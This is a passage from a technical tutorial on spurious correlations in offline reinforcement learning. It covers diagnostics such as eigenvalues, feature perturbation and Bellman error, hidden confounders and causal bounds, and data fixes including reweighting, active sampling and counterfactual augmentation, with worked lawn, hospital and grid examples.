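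For two features scaled to a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, where c is their correlation. They are 1.5 and 0.5 for the whole log above, 1 and 1 for the records of doing nothing, and 2 and 0 for the records of watering. The eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to the difference between the grass and pool features, which determines what to do when the grass is dry and the pool is empty.

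The eigenvalues of the feature correlation matrix can show linear dependence that pairwise correlations miss. If a tenth feature is the sum of nine independent ones with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.33, but one eigenvalue is zero.

Whether an eigenvalue is small enough to cause concern depends on the number of records. In ordinary least squares, the uncertainty about a contrast shrinks as the eigenvalue times the number of records grows, so 100,000 records with an eigenvalue of 0.02 give the same precision as 2,000 with an eigenvalue of 1. No number of records makes up for an eigenvalue of zero. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early can also prevent the model from learning a contrast with a small eigenvalue, as in the lawn example with 1% disagreement. You can judge that risk by recomputing the eigenvalues with the features scaled as they are in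 training.

Large eigenvalues do not guarantee correct actions. In the four-state problem, a₁ has a single weight, and at p = 0.7 the average square of its feature is 1.17, far from zero, yet the program chooses the wrong action in both states. The error comes from a missing feature, which the matrix cannot reveal because it contains only the features that exist. The last layer of a neural network can also lack a feature. If the network has learned to ignore the grass, that layer has no grass feature to examine, so the counts should use the original inputs.

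### Change one feature and hold the others fixed

Next, an analyst can change one feature at a time in the logged states, recompute the greedy action and record how often the action changes. This requires no new data. In the original lawn example with k = 2, changing the pool alters the action in every logged state and changing the grass alters it in none, which is the opposite of what a correct program would do.

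It helps to record the estimates as well as the actions. With 1% disagreement and a penalty of λ = 0.05, changing the pool never alters the action. But emptying the pool lowers the estimate for watering dry grass from 0.98 to 0.03, so a slightly stronger penalty would have produced the wrong action.

This test reveals which features the choice depends on. Whether it should depend on them is a question about the task, and someone has to know the answer or find it out by acting. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, proposed a procedure that does the latter in a simulator:

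1. Find the *critical states*, whose estimated value is higher than that of every state one action away. They usually come just before a large reward.
2. Train one network to act on different subsets of the features. Part of its input is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features are available, and training picks a new list for each run through the task.
3. In each critical state, set one feature at a time to other values. Keep the altered states that were rare in the program's experience, which at the threshold used in the experiments means those it had met at most once.
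4. From each altered state, run the original policy and the restricted ones for a few steps. Flag the critical state if a restricted policy earns far more than the original.

The last step needs the comparison because changing a feature can make the task impossible for every policy. If a policy that lacks one feature succeeds where the original fails, the original probably wrongly relied on that feature.

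Gajcin and Dusparic tried this on a taxi in a 5 × 5 grid that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the program would rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states, with an average of 8.81 altered versions each. It flagged four of these states, the drop-off points, which are the only critical states where the destination matters. In a second task, a car had learned to copy the vehicle in front and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two critical states, the one in which the light is red and the vehicle in front drives on.

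The traffic task also shows why one list of good and bad features may not suit a whole task. At a red light, the movement of the vehicle in front is misleading, but elsewhere the car needs it to avoid a collision. Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both programs to use different features in different parts of the task, and the procedure then flagged nothing.

They had built the faults in deliberately, so these results show that the procedure can find a known fault in a small task. They also tested only 4 of the 32 possible feature subsets for the taxi and 3 of 64 for the car, and worked out by hand which parts of the task needed different features. The procedure would miss mistakes outside the critical states. The main obstacle for offline learning is the need for a simulator. Without one, an analyst can see that the action changes but cannot measure which action earns more.

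In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an irrelevant cue can control a language model's choice of tool without much effect on the results. The model could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually call for code. In each training run, they added one cue to every question of one kind, such as a tag resembling a web-index reference before each factual question. They then tested the model on the same mathematics questions with and without the tag.

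On GSM8K, a set of math problems, the search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, an increase of 39.2 percentage points. The increase was only 1.4 points for a model trained without the cue. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so testing only the answers would have shown almost no effect. After training with a different cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, the harm was visible in the model's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it.

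Cues that suggest programming, such as the first line of a Python script, had no comparable effect on the mathematics questions. These cues may be weaker, or the effect may have been small because the model made little progress in mathematics during training, whereas its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues. Programming cues raised unnecessary searches on factual questions by at most 3.5 points, and search cues did not clearly increase the use of Python on mathematics questions. The effect was large only when the model had learned the task and the cue's meaning matched the tool. The role of learning is less certain than the role of matching meaning, because the study compared only two tasks and ran each condition once.

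The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. The answer-tag cue increased searches on harder mathematics questions by 21.7 points when all the training questions with the cue were factual, by about 12 points when 90% or 80% were, and by at most 2.1 points when 70% or fewer were. Penalizing each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary reduced the increase to 0.3 points or less for all three search cues.

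These models produced new answers throughout training and received rewards for them, so they were not trained offline. The study supports testing with and without a cue, but it does not estimate how often offline value functions have this fault.

### Report the disagreement states separately

An average over the log mostly reflects the states in which the features agree. With 1% disagreement and λ = 0.10, the lawn program earns an average of 0.49 per decision in the log's mix of states, close to the best possible 0.50. Separate averages for the two groups of states show the fault, because the program earns 0.50 per decision where the features agree and −0.50 where they disagree.

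Results for small groups should include the number of records, because a group with no mistakes in 30 decisions could still have a true error rate of about 10%. The report should list groups with no records as untested, because leaving them out would make the results look complete.

Grouping the errors by state-action pair can also expose a shared weight. In the four-state problem at p = 0.7, the estimate for a₁ is on average 51.6 below its target in s₁ and 96.3 above it in s₂. With hundreds of records per pair, errors this large cannot be due to chance, and their opposite signs suggest that one weight is being fitted to two different values. Grouping does not reveal errors that bootstrapping has spread to other pairs, such as the overestimate of a₂ in s₁, because their targets contain the same mistake.

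*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups states with similar predicted values and compares each group's average prediction with its average target. This requires no list of suspect features. However, if a group contains a few disagreement states and many correctly valued ones, the errors on the disagreement states nearly vanish in the average.

Records that helped to choose the value function or policy are also a poor test of it. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case with data from a simulated walking robot, where a language model set the rule for choosing among candidates. The rule gave most weight to predicting actions well in states followed by high rewards, and some to states where the robot was nearly at rest, as it is at the start. The chosen candidate did slightly better than a baseline on the near-rest states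 used for selection, but worse on such states in a separate audit.

### Why low Bellman error can miss the fault

Many practitioners would start with a different number, the *Bellman error*. It is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

ε(s,a) = Q(s,a) − expected value of [ r + γQ(s′,a′) ]

Here a′ is the action that the policy under evaluation takes in the next state. If ε is zero for every possible state-action pair, all the estimates are correct. But in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed two reasons why the values can have a large error even when the Bellman error is low.

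The first is cancellation. If Δ(s,a) is the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value, then

ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ × expected value of Δ(s′,a′)

With γ = 0.99, estimates that are all 100 too high have a Bellman error of only 1. A uniform error doesn't change which action looks best, but an error confined to some states can. Suppose the estimates are 100 too high in a set of states that the policy never leaves. An action that leads there can then be overestimated by 99 with zero Bellman error, so it will look better than an accurately estimated alternative whose true value is less than 99 higher.

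The second reason is that the log may be missing records. If it contains a transition but nothing about what follows, an error in the next state's value can exactly cancel an error in the current state's value. Even in the simpler lawn example, every perfect fit has zero Bellman error on the log, including the fits that choose the wrong action whenever the features disagree.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether a lower Bellman error means more accurate values, using five simulated robots and data from increasingly noisy versions of an expert policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, *fitted Q-evaluation*, works like fitted Q-iteration but estimates the value of a given policy. On the noisiest data from a humanoid robot, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were wrong by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had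 a Bellman error of 484 and was wrong by 10%. It gave more accurate values on every dataset from a noisy policy, usually with a far higher Bellman error. The simulations were deterministic, so random transitions cannot explain the result.

Bellman error was more useful for comparing value functions from the same algorithm on data from the policy being evaluated, but such data is rarely available in offline learning. In a simulated investment problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the log came from the best policy and covered 11 of 4,795 possible state-action pairs. Two methods of fitting the values both produced policies that chose the best action in only about 6–8% of states.

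When transitions are random, choosing the value function with the smallest one-step error can mean choosing the wrong one, because each record shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to state B or state C, which end the task with rewards of 0 and 10. With γ = 1, the true values of A, B and C are 5, 0 and 10. The value of A always differs from its one-step target by 5, so the average squared error over both steps is 12.5. The wrong values 5, 2.5 and 7.5 differ from every target by 2.5, so their average squared error is only 6.25.

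van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid squaring the error. For each two candidates Qᵢ and Qⱼ, they multiply the one-step error of Qᵢ by the difference Qᵢ − Qⱼ and average the product over records kept out of training. Random noise has either sign and cancels in this average. If Qⱼ is correct, the difference is exactly the error of Qᵢ, so the average is sensitive to the places where Qᵢ is wrong. After subtracting a penalty that allows for the possibility that no candidate is correct, they choose the candidate with the lowest worst-case score against all the others.

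On data from a simulated hopping robot, this method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method, and on a wider benchmark the two performed about equally well. Its guarantees require either a condition on how the errors of successive pairs relate, or a log that covers what the evaluated policy would do. In the original lawn example, the perfect fits agree on every logged state, so all the scores are zero and the method cannot choose between the fits.

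### Why the log may endorse the wrong policy

An estimate of the finished policy's return can repeat the fault if it uses the same log and features. In the four-state problem at p = 0.7, the learned policy loses 45, but fitted Q-evaluation with the same three weights estimates its value at 51.3. It estimates the best policy's value at only 48.8, so it ranks the wrong policy higher. A second log with the same mix of records would give the same result.

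An evaluation that doesn't use the shared weight can reveal the fault. If the log keeps whole tasks together, the evaluation can use the tasks in which the behaviour policy took a₂ and then a₁, as the learned policy does. All of them have a recorded return of −45. This works well for two decisions, but few records will match a policy's choices over hundreds of steps. The original lawn log has no matching records for the disagreement states.

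### What recorded features cannot reveal

Some faults don't show up in any of these checks. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's log records whether each patient received a treatment and whether they recovered, but not how severe their case was. Half the cases are severe and half are mild, and the doctors treated 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Recovery if treated | Recovery if not treated |
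|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mild cases | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average in the log | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Average if everyone received the same care | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Treatment helps both groups, but it looks harmful in the log because most of the treated patients were severely ill. The recorded recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.54 for treated patients and 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.75 for untreated patients. Half of all patients are severe cases, so if everyone received treatment, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70.

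da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in general terms. If u is the hidden cause, the log and the decision require different averages:

recorded reward = sum over u of E[ r | s,a,u ] × P(u | s,a)

reward if the program chooses a = sum over u of E[ r | s,a,u ] × P(u | s)

The two agree when the hidden cause has the same distribution for every logged action. Here, severe cases make up 90% of treated patients but only half of all patients.

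A learner with one table entry per action would estimate recovery at 0.54 with treatment and 0.75 without it, and have zero Bellman error. The log has equally many records of each action and no features to change or group by. Changing the checks' settings would not help, because a hospital where severity made no difference and treatment really lowered recovery from 0.75 to 0.54 would produce the same log. The right decision in that hospital would be different.

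### Bounds on values under a hidden cause

Recent methods give up on finding the exact value and compute the lowest value compatible with the log. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this lower bound:

L(s,a) = P(a|s) × [ r̄ + γ × expected value of max L(s′,a′) ] + (1 − P(a|s)) × [ r_min + γ × min over s′ of max L(s′,a′) ]

P(a|s) is how often the behaviour policy chose a in state s, r̄ is the average reward recorded when it did, and r_min is the lowest possible reward. The first term uses the recorded results of a. The second covers the times the policy chose another action. The hidden circumstances may have been different at those times, so this term uses the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. Using the highest possible reward and the best next state instead gives an upper bound.

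In the hospital, each action makes up half of the log and rewards lie between 0 and 1:

| Action | Recorded recovery | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Do not treat | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.875 |

The true values lie within the bounds, but a program that chooses the action with the higher lower bound would treat no one. This is the worse decision, even though the lower bound of 37.5% recovery is correct.

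In a one-step task with two actions, these bounds can never prove that one action is better, however much data the log contains. The lower bound for treatment is always at most the share of patients treated, and the upper bound for no treatment is always at least that share.

The bound assumes that the action set is finite, the range of rewards is known, and the hidden cause takes an independent value at each step. A patient's genetic makeup would violate the last assumption in a treatment with several stages, because it stays the same throughout.

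Li and colleagues built the bound into DQN and tested it on twelve Atari games. A skilled program played with the full screen visible, while the learner saw only part of it. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner couldn't see the opponent's paddle. The skilled player aimed at the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better to the learner than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the skilled player scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04 and ordinary DQN with the same kind of data averaged 0.10. The new method outscored the skilled player in seven games.

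It is hard to say how much of this gain came from handling the hidden cause. Ostrovski and colleagues found that DQN generally fails on another player's data even when nothing is hidden, and the bound also lowers the estimates for actions the player rarely took. A comparison with an established offline method such as CQL would help separate these effects, but the main results don't include one. The hidden paddle also moves little between frames, which does not fit the assumption of a fresh hidden cause at every step. The log was not strictly fixed either, because the learner received new transitions from the skilled player throughout training.

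Narrower bounds need further assumptions. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) caution in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the usefulness of causal methods depends on how good those assumptions are. In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) add a smoothness assumption for programs that must reach a goal. In their main example, a short route passes beside lava, and an expert who can feel the wind moves forward only when it is safe. The log contains almost no accidents on this route, so a learner that cannot feel the wind overvalues the route.

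The CauCRL method trains a model to predict where action a would have led when the expert chose a′. If a and a′ are the same, the log records the outcome. If they differ, the model is biased towards predicting bad outcomes, but it must predict similar results for similar actions in similar states. These bad outcomes come from a second dataset, which records where less skilled behaviour ended up, for instance in the lava. The method then estimates values from simulated futures in which the learner chooses the actions.

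| Task | CauCRL, success rate | Standard contrastive method, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor beside lava | 0.919 | 0.513 |
| Maze with a swamp | 1.00 | 0.347 |
| Four-legged robot and falling rocks | 0.815 | 0.629 |

In the swamp maze, CauCRL always took the detour, while the standard method always took the short route through three cells, each of which trapped the program with probability 0.3. The standard method's success rate was close to 0.7³ = 0.343, the chance of crossing all three cells safely without knowing the state of the swamp.

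All three tasks offered a safe detour, which favours a cautious method. In a task where the short route was harmless, the same caution could lead to needless detours. For the four-legged robot, CauCRL also trained on crossings that the researchers forced when the expert would have waited. These records include the results of ignoring the hidden danger, which most logs lack. The smoothness assumption would not help the hospital either, because treating and not treating are dissimilar actions.

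### Matching symptoms to causes

The same log can have more than one of these faults. Refitting the value function on random halves of the log helps identify chance errors, since the action that looks best by chance usually differs between halves.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Well-recorded pairs have large average errors with opposite signs, and more records do not reduce them | Shared weights |
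| An eigenvalue is near zero for some action, and changing one feature in that contrast alters the greedy action | Agreeing features |
| The greedy action has few records, and refitting on random halves of the log often gives a different choice | Chance |
| The checks find nothing, but results in use fall short of the estimates, or the people who chose the logged actions knew something that the log omits | Hidden cause |

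## Correcting the problem by changing the data

An analyst who has identified one of these faults can sometimes repair it without changing the learning method. The easiest option is to give some existing records more weight in training. Building synthetic records requires knowledge of how the task works, and collecting new ones can be expensive or dangerous.

### Giving rare records more weight

Suppose the lawn example has k = 2 and a log of 10,000 records, 100 of them from the disagreement states. *Reweighting* multiplies each record's squared error by a chosen weight. The 100 disagreement records and the other 9,900 get equal total weight if each disagreement record has a weight of 5,000/100 = 50 and each of the others has a weight of 5,000/9,900, or about 0.505. The total weight stays at 10,000, but the weighted average of xz drops from 0.98 to 0, so the pool no longer predicts the state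 of the grass.

Exact least squares already gives the right answer on this log, so reweighting the data helps only when training penalises large model weights or stops early. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.10, reweighting raises the estimate for watering dry grass beside an empty pool from −0.20 to 0.91. With gradient descent starting from zero, reweighting makes the same estimate positive from the first step instead of from step 147.

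The usual measure of what reweighting costs is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (sum of the record weights)² / (sum of their squares)

A weighted average of noisy rewards is as precise as an ordinary average of n_eff records. Here n_eff is 10,000² / (100 × 50² + 9,900 × 0.505²), or about 396.

Although this removes 96% of the data, if the rewards were noisy, ordinary least squares would estimate the weight on the grass no less precisely than from the original log, because only the 100 rare records can separate the grass from the pool. Estimates of the weights on other features would become less precise. If the reward also depended on the wind, and the wind were unrelated to the grass and the pool, the standard error of the wind's weight would become five times as large.

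A smaller correction often gives most of the benefit:

| Weight of each rare record | Rare records' share of the total | Effective sample size | Estimate, dry and empty, λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 8,609 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5,500 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2,152 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 396 | 0.91 |

A weight of 5 is enough to correct the action and leaves the effective sample size at 86% of the original. Discarding common records until 100 remain would also produce an even split, but would leave only 200 records. If the log had a single rare record, an even split would require weighting it by 5,000, which would reduce the effective sample size to 4, so noise in that one reward could determine which action is chosen.

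Reweighting does not help if the pool and the grass agree in every record, because gradient descent from zero still ends at (0.2, 0.4) whatever the weights. The records where they disagree must also include the action whose estimate needs correcting. When the behaviour policy watered only if the features agreed, a quarter of the log came from disagreement states, but the policy did nothing in all of them. Giving those records more weight would leave the estimate for watering unchanged.

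### Why an even split is no general cure

In the lawn example, one set of feature weights fits both groups of records exactly, so giving more weight to the rare group moves training towards the right answer. In the four-state problem, two pairs with different values share the weight w₁, so reweighting the data only changes how the error is split between them.

An even split makes both actions correct when α = 1.25, but not when α = 1. In that case w₁ and the estimate for a₁ in s₂ are both about 32.7, which is above 30, so the program takes the wrong action in s₂.

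A different split would correct both actions, but finding it requires knowing the true values or testing the resulting policies, and either would reveal the right actions directly. With α = 1.25, weighting records by how often they would occur under a good policy pushes p towards 1, where both actions are wrong.

### Letting the learner select its records

Neural networks usually train on small batches, and a large record weight can make a single update much too large. When gradient descent with η = 0.05 uses one lawn record at a time, each update halves that record's error. With a record weight of 50, the update multiplies the error by −24. *Resampling* avoids these oversized updates by drawing the rare records more often and leaving their weight at 1, which changes the average update in the same way as weighting.

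An analyst can change the data by hand only after identifying the suspect feature. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether they could instead use the learner's uncertainty or error to find the useful records. "Causal confusion" is their term for a policy that reflects spurious correlations in its data. Their learner was CQL with an ensemble of value networks, and it sampled each record with a probability proportional to a score for uncertainty or error.

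One kind of score measures how much the networks disagree. Each network bootstraps from its own estimates, so two networks can differ by a constant that has no effect on the choice of action. To remove such constants, the method compares *advantages*:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − sum over b of p(b) Q(s,b)

Here p(b) is exp Q(s,b) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions. The score is the variance of A(s,a) across the networks, for either the logged action or the greedy one. The alternative score is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between a record's training target and its current estimate.

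Training starts with one pass of uniform sampling, because networks with random weights measure uncertainty poorly. The method then recomputes all scores every four or eight updates. An older technique, prioritised experience replay, also samples by temporal-difference error but can include a correction for the altered mix of records. Gupta and colleagues switched that correction off because training worked better without it.

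The lawn example shows why such scores can work. With 1% disagreement, after ten steps of ordinary gradient descent, the error for watering is 0.01 in the common states and 1.55 in the disagreement states. Sampling the watering records in proportion to these errors would draw the disagreement records about 60% of the time, so the learner would train on a roughly even mix of the two kinds of records without anyone having identified the pool.

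Noise in the rewards weakens the temporal-difference score. If every reward contained a random error of +1 or −1, the average absolute temporal-difference error would be 1 in the common states and still 1.55 in the disagreement states. The disagreement records would then make up only 1.5% of the draws. Such noise doesn't affect the difference between two linear estimates that start from different weights and train on the same records, so the variance score would still pick out the disagreement records.

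Gupta and colleagues built three tasks with planted correlations:

| Task | Planted correlation | Result of sampling by score |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-World: cross a traffic light, often behind other vehicles | A tile in the image flashes yellow whenever the vehicle in front has stopped | Learned about as fast as a program that never saw the tile; uniform sampling took four times as many updates |
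| Maze: find the goal | The goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 episodes and at a random place in 200 | Reached the best reward of uniform sampling in half the updates |
| Enduro, an Atari racing game | The image displays the player's previous action | Reached a best reward about 40% higher than uniform sampling |

In Traffic-World, obeying the tile would be optimal in 98% of the 7,000-episode log. The researchers tested the program in four situations, three of which were rare (for example, a red light with no vehicle in front and no flashing tile). After one pass of uniform training, the records in which the tile flashed but the car rightly moved forward had variance scores around the 98th percentile. Sampling by temporal-difference error was less reliable in this task, and its results varied widely between training runs.

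An appendix swaps the two episode counts for the maze, but the main text agrees with the table. Programs trained with uniform sampling could still reach the top-right corner of difficult mazes, so they were wrong only about where the goal was. Both kinds of sampling eventually reached similar rewards with random goals. An analyst who tested only on the log's own mix of mazes would have seen the reward level off after 10,000 to 20,000 updates and might have stopped training before the program learned to look for the goal elsewhere.

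Enduro gives the clearest gain in final reward, but the choice of game favours the method. Gupta and colleagues had trained CQL on 20 Atari games with and without the previous action in the image, and only a few games showed the confusion. They picked Enduro because the harm there was consistent. They also trained on random subsets of its log:

| Share of the log | Uniform | Variance, logged action | Variance, greedy action | Temporal-difference error |
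|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 780 | 560 | 560 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 | 810 | 820 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |

They conclude that more data is unlikely to resolve the confusion if the mix stays skewed. A larger log did help uniform sampling, whose score rose from 470 to 660. But sampling by variance for the logged action scored higher with half the log than uniform sampling did with 90% of it.

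The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. The researchers trained an ensemble of three networks and an ensemble of ten on identical records, chosen using the uncertainty of one ensemble or the other. The small ensemble learned faster on records chosen using the large one's uncertainty, and the large ensemble learned more slowly on records chosen using the small one's. Only the records changed for each ensemble, so they must account for the difference in speed.

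Repeatedly sampling the same transition can cause problems in tasks that use bootstrapping. In short tasks with rare rewards, it sometimes made the estimates for neighbouring state-action pairs diverge. Limiting the size of each update partly solved this, as did scoring whole episodes instead of single transitions, because the learner then also updated the steps that led to the high-scoring transition.

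All these methods need records that contradict the spurious feature. The original lawn log has none, so both scores would fall to zero once the estimates fit it. The experiments also used simulator tests after every pass through the data to find the best stage of training. Without a simulator, an offline learner would need another way to decide when to stop.

### Removing the records behind failures

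For the robot that pulled books from a shelf, a test of the trained policy identified which demonstrations to remove. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects the policy's success. They first let the trained robot attempt the task several times and score each attempt R = 1 for success or −1 for failure. For a demonstration D, they then calculate

influence of D = average over attempts of (R/H) × sum of the effects of D's steps on the actions taken

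where H is the number of steps in an attempt. An effect is positive if giving a demonstrated step more weight in training would make the robot's action more likely. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts therefore gets a negative score. The calculation uses derivatives of the training loss, so the researchers can estimate the result of removing a demonstration without retraining the robot each time.

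The bookshelf demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but not of each combination of motion and background. The method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Removing half of the demonstrations based on their scores made the combinations more balanced, which raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports 25 trials for each rate, so the rates correspond to 11 and 21 successes. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

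Two other ways of selecting demonstrations worked less well. A measure of demonstration quality favoured the horizontal pulls because they varied less, and it brought almost no improvement. Another method trained a classifier to distinguish states in successful and failed attempts. The classifier appeared to associate failure with the book stacked on top, which was present in the failed attempts, although the white background had triggered the wrong motion. A method based on what failures have in common can therefore also pick up a spurious correlation.

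The same approach helped a robot that had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Twice as many demonstrations showed the robot sliding the bin into place as showed it lifting the bin. When the researchers changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, sliding stopped working and the original policy failed every time. After they selected demonstrations by influence, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. But in a simulated task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

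The method requires running the trained policy, which a strictly offline setting does not allow. These robots also learned by imitation, so the bookshelf result does not show how much the same change would improve a value function.

### Combining parts of different records

When the log contains no disagreement records, an analyst may be able to construct some. *Counterfactual data augmentation* splits recorded states into parts that do not influence each other, then combines parts from different records. Augmentation by symmetry transforms one record at a time, for example by mirroring it.

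Take two watering records from the original lawn log, one with dry grass, a crowded pool and a reward of 1, the other with soaked grass, an empty pool and a reward of −1. Exchanging the pool readings creates two new records:

| Grass | Pool | Reward if it stays with the grass | Reward if it stays with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | empty | 1 | −1 |
| soaked | crowded | −1 | 1 |

The reward should stay with the grass, because the crowd has no effect on the reward. Adding these records makes the correct weights, (1, 0), the only perfect fit. But an analyst who believed that the reward depended on the pool would keep the reward with the pool, and the only perfect fit would then be (0, 0.5), which ignores the grass. The original log fits both beliefs equally well. The new records add the analyst's assumption about the task, so if that assumption is wrong, the weights will be wrong too.

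Here the analyst could get the same result by deleting the pool feature. Recombination is more useful when both parts matter. Write the state as two parts, u and v, and suppose that the action directly affects only u. The new transitions are valid if

P(u′,v′ | u,v,a) = P(u′ | u,a) × P(v′ | v)

The next value of u must therefore depend only on u and the action, and the next value of v only on v. The analyst can then take u, a and u′ from one record and v and v′ from another, and the result has the same probabilities as a real transition from the combined state. Similarly, if the reward is the sum of one amount for u and another for v, the analyst must know both amounts, because the total alone does not show how to divide it.

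This condition must hold in the new combination as well as in the original records. For example, a warehouse dataset might contain one record in which cart A drives along aisle 3 while cart B stands in aisle 7, and another in which cart B stands in aisle 3 while cart A is elsewhere. The carts do not affect each other in either record, but combining A's movement from the first with B's position from the second could produce a transition in which A drives through B. A learner trained on this transition would treat the route as clear.

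The condition fails if a hidden cause affects both next values. If the lawn task continued from day to day, for example, hot weather would dry the next day's grass and fill the next day's pool. A record that combined the grass from one day with the pool from another could then describe a change that never happens. A correlation between the two parts in the log, which the method is meant to remove, does not break the condition.

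Recombination also adds no evidence about either part on its own. A hundred records can produce up to 10,000 combinations, but if one movement of cart A succeeded by luck, all hundred combinations that contain it repeat the same lucky result.

Generating the missing records with a learned model still requires an assumption. A linear reward model trained on the original lawn log by gradient descent from zero would have the same error as the value estimate. With k = 2, it would predict a reward of −0.6 for watering dry grass beside an empty pool, and a learner trained on its synthetic records would learn that error.

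### Collecting the missing records

New records are most useful when they come from the disagreement states. The lawn log has 100 disagreement records out of 10,000. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.10, the estimate for dry grass and an empty pool becomes positive once disagreement records exceed about 1.8% of the log. Adding 84 records from the disagreement states, half of them showing watering, would be enough, but adding a million records with the original 1% rate of disagreement would not.

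When the cause of a spurious correlation is hidden, correcting the problem requires new records in which actions are chosen differently. The hospital's log does not include severity, so nobody can reweight it by severity. If the hospital assigned treatment at random to half of 400 new patients, severity would no longer influence who received it. The expected recovery rates would be 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without, and the trial would rank the two correctly about 99.9% of the time. Such a trial may be unethical when doctors have good reason to treat particular patients.

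When nobody knows which states will matter, there is a theoretical case for spreading the data evenly over state-action pairs. Santos and colleagues measure how poorly a data distribution μ supports another distribution β, which a policy might produce, by summing β(s,a)²/μ(s,a) over all pairs. In the worst case, β falls entirely on the pair with the fewest records, and the sum equals one divided by that pair's share of the data. This worst-case sum is lowest when every pair has an equal share.

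The lawn task has eight state-action pairs. With 1% disagreement, each of the four rare pairs makes up 0.25% of the data, so the worst-case sum is 400. An even spread reduces it to 8, and a missing pair makes it infinite. Known bounds on the loss of a learned policy multiply a factor of this kind by a measure of how badly the model fits the task. A better spread can therefore reduce the bound, but it does not remove errors caused by a missing feature, as in the four-state problem with α = 1.

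Santos and colleagues then tested offline DQN and CQL in six environments: two grids, a choice between five parallel paths, and three standard control tasks (pendulum, mountain car and cart-pole). Unlike in the four-state problem, the networks were large enough to represent the true action values, and the transitions were nearly deterministic. They generated logs with policies ranging from the best one to random to deliberately bad. They also made versions of the logs in which every state-action pair appeared at least once. The three control tasks have continuous states, so they divided these into small ranges to measure which pairs appeared.

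Both algorithms tended to get higher rewards from logs with high *entropy*, in which the records are spread evenly over the state-action pairs. Some logs with low entropy also worked well, and a log did not have to cover every pair. In mountain car, DQN reached 0.97 of the reference reward with a log that covered 68% of the pairs and 0.94 with an even log that covered them all. The average error in its values was higher with the first log (2.45) than with the second (1.98).

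DQN often failed on logs from policies that nearly always acted optimally. Some random actions in the log improved its results, but too many made them worse in some environments. Ensuring that every state-action pair appeared at least once helped DQN substantially in all six environments. In the grids, this requires very few of each log's 50,000 transitions, since there are only 320 pairs. CQL already learned well from the narrow, near-optimal logs, and the extra coverage made little difference there.

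CQL did better than DQN when the log was missing some state-action pairs, but DQN did better when the log included every pair, especially if the behaviour policy was far from optimal. Santos and colleagues attribute this to CQL's pessimism, which stops errors from spreading but also makes it undervalue good actions that have few records. If good but rare records are added to a log, the learner may therefore need to be less pessimistic.

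Both algorithms earned less reward as the log's distribution moved away from that of the best policy, even when the log contained every state-action pair. Santos and colleagues suggest that some distributions prevent values from spreading back through the task. Their settings for the grids make this plausible. With 100 transitions per batch, a transition recorded once would be sampled about 200 times over 100,000 updates, but only about twice between updates of the network that supplies the targets. Sampling such transitions more often might help, but they left that test for later work.

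These experiments give more evidence about coverage than about correlated features. In the grids and the path task, each state's features were random numbers, which removed most of the resemblance between states that could cause errors. The researchers also compared logs from different policies rather than reweighting one log, so their conclusion that reweighting or discarding records can substantially improve offline learning is an inference from those comparisons.

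### Diversity, quality and size

For new environments, varied training data can matter more than how well the behaviour policy performed. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) studies tasks in which a program generates new layouts, so a policy must handle layouts it has not seen. The training data came from three stages of another agent's learning. Diverse demonstrations helped more in new layouts than near-optimal ones.

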